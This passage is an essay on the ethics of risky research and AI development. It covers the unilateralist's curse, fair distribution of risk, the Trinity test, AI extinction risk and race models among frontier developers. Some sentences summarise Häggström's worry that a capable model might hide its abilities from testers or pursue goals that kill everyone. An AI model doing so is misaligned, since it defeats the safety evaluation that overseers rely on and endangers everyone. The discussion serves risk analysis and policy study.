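When others' choices don't follow one's own, imagining that everyone does the same doesn't make it happen. Studtmann (2015), in *Universalized Prisoner's Dilemma With Risk*, describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players can choose to "universalize" and receive whatever they would have got if both had made the same move. He considers the objection that no real prisoner can choose this, since the other prisoner may still confess. He answers that the model is meant to predict how people who trust each other behave, not to describe the options they have. This is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't help a prisoner decide whether to trust the other one.

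So when choices aren't linked, anyone who relies on the universalization test needs a moral reason for it. Lyons's appeal to fairness could be that reason, but it applies only when others are actually restraining themselves and the agent could take advantage of them. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Alger and Weibull's agent needs a higher *k* to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector, because defecting against a cooperator gains more. If fairness were the whole reason, we would expect the agent to need a lower *k* with a cooperator.

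Stopping is hardest to defend when the director is impartial and certain that the other nine laboratories will carry on whatever she does. If she stops, she takes advantage of nobody, but she also protects nobody and leaves the world 1.1 worse off by following a rule that no one else follows.

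## Allowing for error in one's own estimate

If the impartial director stops alone, she leaves the world 1.1 worse off, assuming her laboratory's research is worth 5. If it is worth only 3, she leaves the world about 0.9 better off. All the calculations so far depend on estimates like this one, which are sometimes wrong. So even someone who cares only about consequences can have a reason to follow a rule when, by her own calculation, making an exception would have better consequences.

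Suppose that breaking a safety rule does more good than harm in 5% of cases, and that a careful person judges 90% of cases correctly. In 1,000 cases, she rightly breaks the rule in 45 of the 50 exceptions but wrongly breaks it in 95 of the 950 ordinary cases. If breaking the rule wrongly does as much harm as breaking it rightly does good, she does worse than someone who never breaks it. Judging each case would be better only if the good from a right decision to break the rule were more than about 2.1 times the harm from a wrong one.

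### The unilateralist's curse

Errors do more damage when any one of several people could take the same step. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they "could do little harm". Many other people could have done this but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

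In their model, several agents all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can carry out a project alone, and its value is the same whoever does it. Nobody knows that value. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is independent of the others' errors and as likely to be too high as too low. Each goes ahead if her own estimate is positive. If *v* is the true value, *N* is the number of agents, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, then for a harmful project:

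chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − *F*(−*v*)^*N*

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An agent then goes ahead only if her error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 58% with five agents, 82% with ten and 91% with 14.

This happens even though nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. The agents' estimates average −1, but the highest of five is typically about +0.2 and the highest of ten about +0.5. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

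The model fits decisions that one agent can make for everybody, such as whether to publish the genome of a dangerous virus. It fits Krueger's careless laboratory less well, because each laboratory that continues the research adds its own risk. But similar selection probably affects who does the research, since scientists who think it too dangerous are more likely to stop. Fouchier's tiny estimate may be right, but the people who do this work would tend to have low estimates even if the true risk were high.

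### Pooling, deferring and raising the threshold

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which tells people in this situation to become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can share what they know, leave the decision to the group, or demand a higher estimate before acting. Under the same assumptions, these are the chances that a project goes ahead with five agents:

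| How the five decide | True value −1 | True value +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts if her own estimate is positive | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only if her own estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They act if the average of their estimates is positive | 1% | 99% |

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest person decide. Even this rule reduces the danger to that of a single agent. Requiring a second agent to join in also helps, but not enough in a large group. The chance that at least two agents wrongly favour the project is 18% with five agents and 49% with ten.

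Raising the threshold requires no communication. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, when the projects' true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is above zero because an agent's choice matters only if nobody else goes ahead, and in that case the others probably had lower estimates than hers.

The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies this reasoning to researchers who each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Suppose there are five researchers, publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each researcher's impression is right 75% of the time. One of them thinks publication would be good. If the others would publish whenever they thought so too, her choice matters only if all four think it would be bad. In that case, publication has a 1 in 28 chance of being good, so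 she should not publish.

But if all five follow this reasoning and keep quiet whatever they think, she learns nothing from the others' silence and should trust her own impression again. The post's solution is for those with a good impression to publish only some of the time. In a group of 15 researchers, each one with a good impression would publish about 15% of the time. A harmful paper would then have a 43% chance of appearing, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own impression. A good paper would have an 18% chance of never appearing. A majority vote would reduce both chances to under 2%.

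So someone who applied the single-act test perfectly would already allow for the curse. She would do so even if nobody else did, because the more readily others would act, the more she learns from the fact that they haven't. Allowing for the curse alone is therefore easier to justify than stopping alone when nine other laboratories carry on. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation, and think a rule consequentialist could plausibly include a simpler norm of deference in the best set of rules.

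People seem to need a rule like this. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants often went ahead when a project looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that looked worthwhile. Overall, they acted too often, but less so when only a few people could act and those people knew the stakes were high.

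Deferring to the group can mean obeying existing laws, holding a vote, or, if a vote is impossible, imagining how it would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to this until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

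As with the universalization test, the result of a vote depends on who is included. A vote among the 14 laboratories that modify bird flu viruses would leave out any that had considered the work and decided it was too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues note that this could skew the vote in favour of going ahead. They also see a case for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

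### When deference makes things worse

The curse can also block good projects, so it is not a general argument for caution. If a project worth +1 needs the consent of all five agents, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. An agreement to stop dangerous research would have the same problem if it needed every laboratory's signature. Under the principle of conformity, people in such cases should be slower to refuse.

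Pooling also works less well when people make the same mistakes. If half the variance in the five agents' errors comes from a shared source, such as a flawed study, the curse is weaker, and the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%. But the chance that their average estimate is wrongly positive rises from 1% to 10%, and adding more people with the same shared error cannot bring it below about 8%. A comment on the blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru. A vote would then make one person's estimate look like a broad consensus.

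People can learn much less from watching what others do than from asking them what they know. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who see each other's past actions but not the private information behind them. If that information has normally distributed errors, any number of such people will eventually be more likely to make a mistake than four people who share all their information.

Deference can also silence someone who is right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives other examples, including the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including lawsuits and loss of funding.

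Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the dissenters who succeeded better than those who did harm. They accept that if people are already too reluctant to act alone, removing the curse could make things worse. They also assume in their model that everyone has equally good information and the same aims. Both assumptions may have been false of Ellsberg's colleagues, some of whom had worked on the policies the papers exposed. A dissenter who knows something the others don't has a much better case for acting than one who has only reached a different conclusion from the same facts.

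Institutions in many fields already correct for the curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that a researcher who finds a promising drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

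### Errors that favour the agent

So far the errors have been as likely to make a project look worse as better. But people who would gain from a project have a motive to believe it is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of Bostrom and colleagues' paper, treats such optimism as a separate problem because it can mislead even a single agent. If each agent's estimate is 1 too high on average, a project worth −1 has a 50% chance of going ahead with one agent and a 97% chance with five.

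Money is the obvious source of this bias, as when employees own shares in the company whose risks they assess. Status is another source, because scientists win prizes for being first, which gives them a reason to conclude that an experiment is safe enough to do now. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for the interests of AI systems, adds that people tend to favour ideas they came up with themselves. Someone who hears the same reassurance from colleagues every day may also come to treat it as evidence.

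Consulting those colleagues can make the problem worse. Suppose everyone's estimate is 1.5 too high. A single agent then has a 69% chance of approving the project worth −1, but five agents who average their estimates have an 87% chance. Averaging reduces the random errors that might have made someone hesitate but leaves the bias they all share. Armstrong complains that researchers accused of taking risks with flu viruses relied on internal reviews and reviewers with closely aligned priorities.

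### Saunders's rules for people who may be wrong

In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), William Saunders proposes rules for people whose judgment may be biased in these ways. He worked for three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He looks for rules that limit the damage if the person following them is wrong, and considers this closer to rule consequentialism than to act consequentialism.

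Saunders thinks nobody should impose a serious risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Anyone arguing for going ahead should examine the costs as rigorously as the benefits, and independent reviewers should check the argument. Benefits of 1.1 times the costs are not enough, but 10 times might be. The decision should have the broadest legitimate authority possible and involve at least some people with no conflict of interest. A company that races because it thinks its victory would be better for the world should write down when it would stop, check how close its rivals are, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation.

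The wide margin works if it is larger than the errors people typically make. Suppose a project's benefits are really half its costs, and estimates of the ratio are typically wrong by a factor of 3 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If five agents each go ahead whenever their estimated benefits exceed the costs, there is a 78% chance that at least one goes ahead. If they require estimated benefits of 10 times the costs, the chance falls to under 2%. But if estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 10, the chance is 40% even with that requirement. Published estimates of laboratory accidents differ by much more than a factor of 10.

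Saunders makes the tenfold margin conditional on being confident that one does not make tenfold errors. This shifts the judgment from the size of the risk to the reliability of the estimate, and someone who is overconfident about the risk will probably be overconfident about the estimate too. The margin also usually rules out projects whose benefits are really five times their costs. Saunders accepts this kind of loss because he fears irreversible disasters more than missed opportunities.

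Independent review could achieve more, because reviewers may not share the agent's bias. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives an example in which ten organizations each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful campaign. If internal and outside critics reduced this to 3%, the chance that none of them launched it would rise from 35% to 74%. The 3% figure is an assumption, though, and any real improvement would depend on who chooses the critics and whether they can reject a campaign.

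According to Saunders, an early draft of OpenAI's safety framework left open whether the company would release a system it had rated a "Critical" risk. After he and several others objected, the company committed to not releasing such systems unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive was still the main judge of whether a system had become safe enough, and could overrule the internal advisory group. Saunders adds that the company could have fired a dissenting adviser and then used a non-disparagement agreement to keep them quiet, although it later took steps to undo those agreements.

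Written stopping conditions have a similar weakness. Saunders suggests that a company should stop racing if it has a large enough lead, or if it or its rivals have changed so that its victory would matter less. Outsiders can partly check a lead by comparing released models. But a company that asks whether it still deserves to win is judging itself, and it has a strong incentive to say yes. Writing the conditions down early helps, because people can then see when the company changes them.

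These rules can move the judgment to people with less to gain, or to a time with less pressure to go ahead, but they don't remove the error. Saunders thinks the safest default for people who find they can't uphold their principles where they work is to leave, as he did. He reports that many or all of those who spoke up with him about "Critical" systems have left too. If the people most worried about a risk are the most likely to resign, those who stay to make the next estimate will be more optimistic on average.

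## Asking whether those put at risk could accept the rule

Both tests add everyone's gains and losses into one total, so a large enough gain to some people can outweigh any loss to others. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. Only one repairman can fix it, and he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just afterwards. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten, so sending him has the higher expected value, both as a single act and as a rule for all factories. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair.

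The same problem arises when the risk to each person is small. Suppose that a month's work at Krueger's careless laboratory saved 30,000 lives instead of 1,000. Even with a 1% chance of killing 2 million people, it would save 9,700 lives a month on balance, and all 14 laboratories together would save about 153,000. The research would pass both tests. But if only rich countries could afford the resulting vaccines, people everywhere else would bear the risk without benefiting. They might reasonably ask why they should accept that, and it would be no answer to say that the research saves more lives in total.

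### Risks that people impose on each other

Driving is the easiest case. Every driver puts strangers at some risk, but nearly everyone drives or relies on people who do, and is better off if driving is generally permitted. Requiring each person's actual consent would be unworkable because, as Hansson points out, any resident could then veto all the traffic in a town, and the drivers could veto her coal fire. The permission therefore has to be judged by whether people could accept it, not whether they have agreed to it.

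In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher used a similar idea to explain when people who cause accidents must pay for them. He calls a risk *reciprocal* if the two sides expose each other to roughly the same degree of danger, as two aircraft flying near each other do. But a pilot also endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no danger to the pilot, so that risk is *nonreciprocal*. In Fletcher's view, victims of nonreciprocal risks have a right to compensation unless the person who caused the harm has an excuse, such as being unable to know of the danger, while victims of reciprocal risks must normally bear their own losses.

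Fletcher contrasts the reciprocity view with the view that victims must bear the cost of any risk whose benefits to the community exceed its costs. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), he traces the reciprocity view to Kantian principles and its rival to utilitarian ones.

Whether a risk is reciprocal depends partly on what the neighbours do. In an English case from the 1860s, water from a new reservoir flooded a nearby coal mine, and the courts made the reservoir's owner pay. Fletcher thinks they would have decided differently in textile country, where many mills had their own reservoirs. By the same reasoning, 14 careless laboratories might have no claim against each other, but people who have never worked with a virus would still have a claim against all of them.

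Fletcher's theory is about who should pay, and people sometimes owe compensation for doing something reasonable. In 1910 a Minnesota court held that a captain was right to keep his ship tied to a dock during a storm, but that its owners still owed $500 for the damage to the dock. So a one-sided risk isn't necessarily wrong to impose. Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, doubts that one-sidedness even settles who should pay. He finds no convincing moral reason for Fletcher's principle and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. The second seems particularly important. Someone who lives under a flight path and flies abroad every summer has less to complain about than a neighbour who never flies, although the planes impose a one-sided risk on both.

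### Hansson's fair system

Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and looks for the conditions that override it. He tries five, each correcting a fault in the one before.

| Imposing a risk on a person is acceptable only if ... | Problem |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to somebody outweighs it | One person can bear the risk for another's gain |
| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | This would stop nearly all traffic, since most strangers' journeys do nothing for her |
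| it benefits her in that way, or it belongs to a system in which several people bear the same risk and she gains overall | People can exchange only risks of the same kind |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work for very little gain |
| it belongs to an *equitable* system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | This is Hansson's proposal |

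The fourth condition can be met even when people gain nothing from the factory next door. One person may breathe the fumes from making a product she never uses, but use something from a distant factory whose neighbours breathe its fumes. Both she and those neighbours can benefit overall. The fifth condition adds that each person must also get a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson calls the proposal preliminary, and the word "equitable" is open to interpretation. But the proposal does change what a defender of a risk has to show. Besides showing that the benefits of the laboratories' research exceed the expected deaths, the defender must be able to tell a person in a country without the vaccines what she gets from the arrangement.

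### Scanlon, and when to judge a risk

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a general moral theory from this kind of question in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to his *contractualism*, an act is wrong if any set of principles that permitted it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, we compare individuals' objections one at a time, without adding them together. In Scanlon's example, a technician at a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. If there were enough viewers, their lost enjoyment might add up to more than his pain. But no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his, so the station must rescue him.

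It is less clear how strong an objection to a risk is. We could judge it *ex ante*, by each person's chances of gain and loss before the outcome is known, or *ex post*, by the full harm to whoever ends up suffering it. In 1998 Scanlon didn't discount the objection by the probability of harm, although he allowed that the probability affects how much care people must take. Taken strictly, this view would make it hard to permit driving, because some people will die on the roads however carefully everyone drives, and dying is a greater harm than having to walk.

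Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, uses vaccines as an example to defend the ex ante view. In a similar case with round figures, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to make only one of two vaccines. Vaccine A saves all the children but leaves each with a permanent limp. Vaccine B gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of none.

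If it is reasonable to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to avoid a certain limp, every child's parents have reason to prefer Vaccine B, and no child has a strong ex ante objection to it. But about 1,000 of the million children will die. On the ex post view, each of them loses their life to spare others a limp, so we should choose Vaccine A. Because the number of deaths doesn't matter on this view, it would favour Vaccine A even if B were expected to fail for only one child in the million. That seems too strict, since parents accept larger risks for smaller benefits all the time.

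Suppose a genetic test can identify the 1,000 children for whom Vaccine B won't work. Each of them is now certain to die if we choose it, and so has an overwhelming objection even on the ex ante view. The same number of children die as before, so critics find it odd that the test makes such a difference. If the children's genes already determine which of them the vaccine will fail, 1,000 were certain to die all along, and we just didn't know which ones. Suikkanen similarly complains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about people's identity.

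A defender of the ex ante view can reply that we have to justify our choice to each child on the evidence we have, and that knowing some child will die is different from knowing which child will. I don't think this fully answers the critics, since it would give a health authority a reason not to run the test. But the alternative is to let the objection of one unlucky person, whoever that turns out to be, rule out a choice that was a good bet for everyone.

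The ex ante view also seems to permit some terrible rules. Everyone in a town might improve their prospects by agreeing that doctors will choose one resident by lot and experiment on him by force. A defender can add that each later step must also be justifiable to the people it affects at the time, which would protect the resident once he is chosen. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If the risk was acceptable to them beforehand, it is unclear what they can complain about later. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

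Everything so far assumes that Vaccine B works or fails separately for each child. If it comes in a single batch that protects either all the children or none of them, each child's chances and the expected number of deaths stay the same, so neither expected value nor each child's ex ante objection distinguishes the two cases. But there is now a 99.9% chance that nobody dies, and the complaint about unidentified victims loses its force because it is no longer certain that anyone will be harmed. There is also a 0.1% chance that all million children die.

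### Many small risks

One practical way to protect individuals is to limit the risk anyone may impose on them. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. But many small risks can add up to a large one, as with Parfit's reactor components. At 1 in 100,000 each, a thousand independent exposures carry a total risk of about 1%, ten thousand carry 9.5%, and seventy thousand carry just over 50%. Enough acts within the limit will push the total past any level we consider intolerable, short of certain death.

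People may not notice this. According to Hansson, epidemiological studies can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if its rate rises by at least about 10%. The lifetime risk of dying from one of the most common diseases is about 10%, so one extra death per hundred people can be indistinguishable from chance. A thousand factories could therefore each keep to the limit of 1 in 100,000 and together kill one person in a hundred without any study showing it.

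Even a contractualist might find nothing to reject when judging each factory separately, because the objection to any one of them is so weak. But people could reasonably reject the permission itself once they see how many factories will use it. This applies the universalization test to the limit, by asking what would happen if every factory used its full allowance. To keep the total risk below 1 in 1,000, a thousand factories would each have to stay below about 1 in a million, and somebody would have to count the factories and tighten the limit when new ones opened. The same difficulty affects any company that measures only the risk it adds to what its competitors already create.

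### The Trinity test

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Three years earlier, some of the physicists who later built the bomb had wondered whether it might kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the scare in a 1991 interview with John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Edward Teller suggested to a group of about eight physicists in Berkeley that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would make more nuclei fuse, perhaps until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later did much better calculations at Los Alamos.

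The calculations compare how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more than it loses, and hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons radiate the energy away. In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts and still found that the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but reaching them would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then considering. The three still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

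The best-known figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the chance turned out to be slightly less. Horgan gives one in three million, which doesn't match Buck's words. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance would mean roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

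There are good reasons to distrust this figure. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible, not improbable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that the 1946 report contains no estimate of the probability and no information from which to calculate one. The figure might reflect what Compton thought, 14 years later, would have been tolerable, but it is not evidence of how large the risk was.

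If Bethe was right about the physics, the only real risk was that he and his colleagues had made a mistake. He told Horgan that he had been completely certain before the test. But he also said that Compton, who hadn't seen the calculations, went on worrying. And Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts at the time of Trinity than they were by then.

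A few physicists on a secret project considered the danger, so they couldn't have asked the public. A farmer in Argentina might have accepted the risk if someone he trusted had checked the calculations, but it is harder to say what he would have been accepting it for. Compton told Buck it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, and by July 1945 Germany had already surrendered.

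### Risking everyone's life with AI

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares Trinity to the release of new AI models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in the technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed. Häggström finds this similar to the 1946 report. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, since that report came out a year after Trinity and doesn't show how sure they were beforehand.

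Häggström's main argument begins with an imagined taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge starts to rise, and the driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would obviously refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release GPT-5. Altman might do far more good than save five minutes, but he would be risking eight billion lives instead of four. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of killing everyone, and unlike the driver, Altman hasn't asked the people he would put at risk. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger obligation than the driver to hold back.

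This depends on a serious risk that advanced AI will develop goals its makers didn't intend and kill everyone while pursuing them. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages. He accepts that others dispute this, but thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their safety tests can show this, because no set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers.

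He asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where the risks of AI are a central issue. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, but he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, so he doesn't rest the case on expected value alone. He also rejects giving each person a veto, for much the same reason as Hansson.

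The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that each person name the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in exchange for advanced AI. He calls this number their *Faust parameter* and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each model release. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 of them. To keep the total risk at 2% across all 35, each release would have to stay below about 0.06%. The risks may not be independent, since a model that does no harm is some evidence that the next one won't either. That evidence is weaker if the next model is much more capable.

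Aaronson accepts a 2% risk from AI because other things also threaten to wipe us out, and AI might save us from them. If those other dangers have a 10% chance of killing everyone within a century, and AI would remove them, taking the 2% risk looks better than never building AI. But we may be able to build it later instead. On these figures, each year of waiting adds only about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so if waiting could eliminate the 2% risk, it would be worth waiting up to 19 years.

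The stronger reply concerns people who will die of ordinary causes during the wait. Suppose, with invented figures, that advanced AI would halve everyone's chance of dying each year, and that waiting one year would cut the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point. A 25-year-old with a 0.1% yearly chance of dying would forgo a 0.05-point reduction in that chance by waiting, in return for the 1-point reduction in the chance of extinction. An 85-year-old with a 10% yearly chance of dying would forgo a 5-point reduction for the same benefit. If both care only about their own survival, the younger person should want to wait and the older one should not.

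A contractualist would compare their objections. If the 25-year-old can otherwise expect 60 more years and the 85-year-old six, going ahead now takes about seven months of expected life from the younger person, while waiting takes about three from the older one, which favours waiting. But if a year's delay reduced the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, going ahead would take less than two months from the younger person and waiting would take more than three from the older one. So the answer depends heavily on how much safer a year's delay would make AI, and people who are confident that it would help a lot, or hardly at all, rarely have much evidence.

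A risk of extinction is like the single batch of vaccine, because most likely nobody dies but everyone might. The ex ante view could therefore permit a gamble with everyone's life if the benefits were large and widely shared. Hansson's condition is harder to meet, because people would also need a fair share of the benefits. Häggström expects that even successful AI would cause havoc in every part of the labour market, so some people would be worse off even if they survived. A national election also wouldn't be enough to obtain everyone's consent, because the leading companies are mostly American and only about 4% of the people they might put at risk live in the United States.

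## Applying both tests to companies in a race

Whether anyone builds advanced AI is mainly up to *frontier developers*, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Several economists and philosophers have modeled what these companies would do if each applied the single-act test to its private value.

The models share a basic structure. Each company divides its effort between speed and safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) wins a large prize, but a disaster hurts every company, whichever one causes it. So each company calculates roughly this:

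expected private value = chance of winning safely × prize − chance of disaster × own loss

Moving faster increases both a company's chance of winning and the chance of disaster. The company would get the whole benefit of winning but bear only its own share of the harm from a disaster.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The losers' precautions don't matter, because the losing teams stop work once another team has won.

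To each team, its own safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 minus the teams' *enmity*. If enmity is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar model, points out that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, perhaps because being first isn't such a big advantage.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.5. That would give it nearly a 50% chance of a safe win instead of nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its own safety until the other team can't gain by going lower still. It reaches that point when:

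leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

Here the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and wins with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were only 0.5, it would choose 0.6. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can choose full safety and still win.

The table shows the average chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and every capability in the range is equally likely. Full safety takes away one point, so capability matters more when the range is four points wide.

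| Teams | Range of capability | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 point | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 points | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 points | 20% | 45% |

Adding teams increases the risk because the top two are then usually closer together. Letting teams know where they stand also increases it, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind knows it must cut safety to stay ahead. A team without that information can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result.

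All the teams would prefer a rule requiring full safety. With five teams and the one-point range, each team would have a 20% chance of a safe win under the rule before learning its capability, compared with about 3% in the race with full information. But a team that learns it is 0.1 behind a fully cautious leader has no chance of a safe win if it follows the rule, and nearly a 90% chance if it breaks it.

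### Racing for a prize with negative value

In *Racing to the Precipice*, winning never leaves a team worse off than a disaster would, so the team always has a reason to race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, which makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race for it anyway.

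In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained why companies join a race that risks catastrophe. A catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

In an invented example, five equal companies race, and whoever wins has a 20% chance of causing a disaster worth −10 to each company. A safe win is worth 2 to the winner and nothing to the others. Winning is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, and a rival's win is worth −0.2 × 10 = −2. A company that races has a one in five chance of winning, so it expects 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.68. If it drops out and the risk stays the same, it expects −2. Racing therefore passes the single-act test on private value, although every company would be better off if none raced.

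This reasoning fails if leaving would make the race noticeably safer. In the example, a company should drop out if its departure would reduce the risk from 20% to less than 16.8%. A company that says it may as well take part assumes its own participation hardly affects the danger.

It is also unclear whether any company would break a rule against racing. If all the others had stopped, a company that raced alone at the same 20% risk would have an expected value of −0.4, so it would do better to stop too. But without competitors it wouldn't need to hurry, and if it could reduce the risk to 10%, going ahead would have an expected value of 0.8. A rule that everyone should develop AGI slowly might therefore be easier to keep than a rule that nobody should develop it.

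Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that committing to go slower can help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This is plausibly because they don't need to go as fast to keep up with a slower rival. But the commitment has to be credible, because once the others have slowed down, the first company could gain by speeding up again. A law that binds every company would solve this problem, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may be why some firms support regulation while still investing heavily in AI.

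In the two-team example in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that made the same commitment to full safety would lose the prize to the other team, which would win with a safety level of just under 0.7. The chance of disaster would fall from 70% to just over 30%. The commitment would pass the single-act test on impartial value, assuming everyone else cares only about avoiding a disaster, but fail it on private value. So whether committing is in a company's own interest depends on whether its rivals would respond by slowing down or by taking the lead.

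### Two companies or ten

More companies don't always make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025) had earlier found the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, every company ends up with a product, and products with fewer restrictions are stronger. The least restricted product determines the risk of a catastrophe. If none occurs, the companies compete for the prize, which stronger products are more likely to win.

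In a race, each company has a reason to match the least careful one, since extra care reduces its chance of winning without reducing the risk. All of them therefore end up only as careful as the company that most wants to win.

Suppose each company considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. The table uses Polborn's formula to give the lowest chance of catastrophe at which no company would want to loosen its restrictions further. A product 10% stronger than a single rival's wins 57% of the time in the less decisive contest and 95% of the time in the more decisive one.

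| Companies | Less decisive contest | More decisive contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
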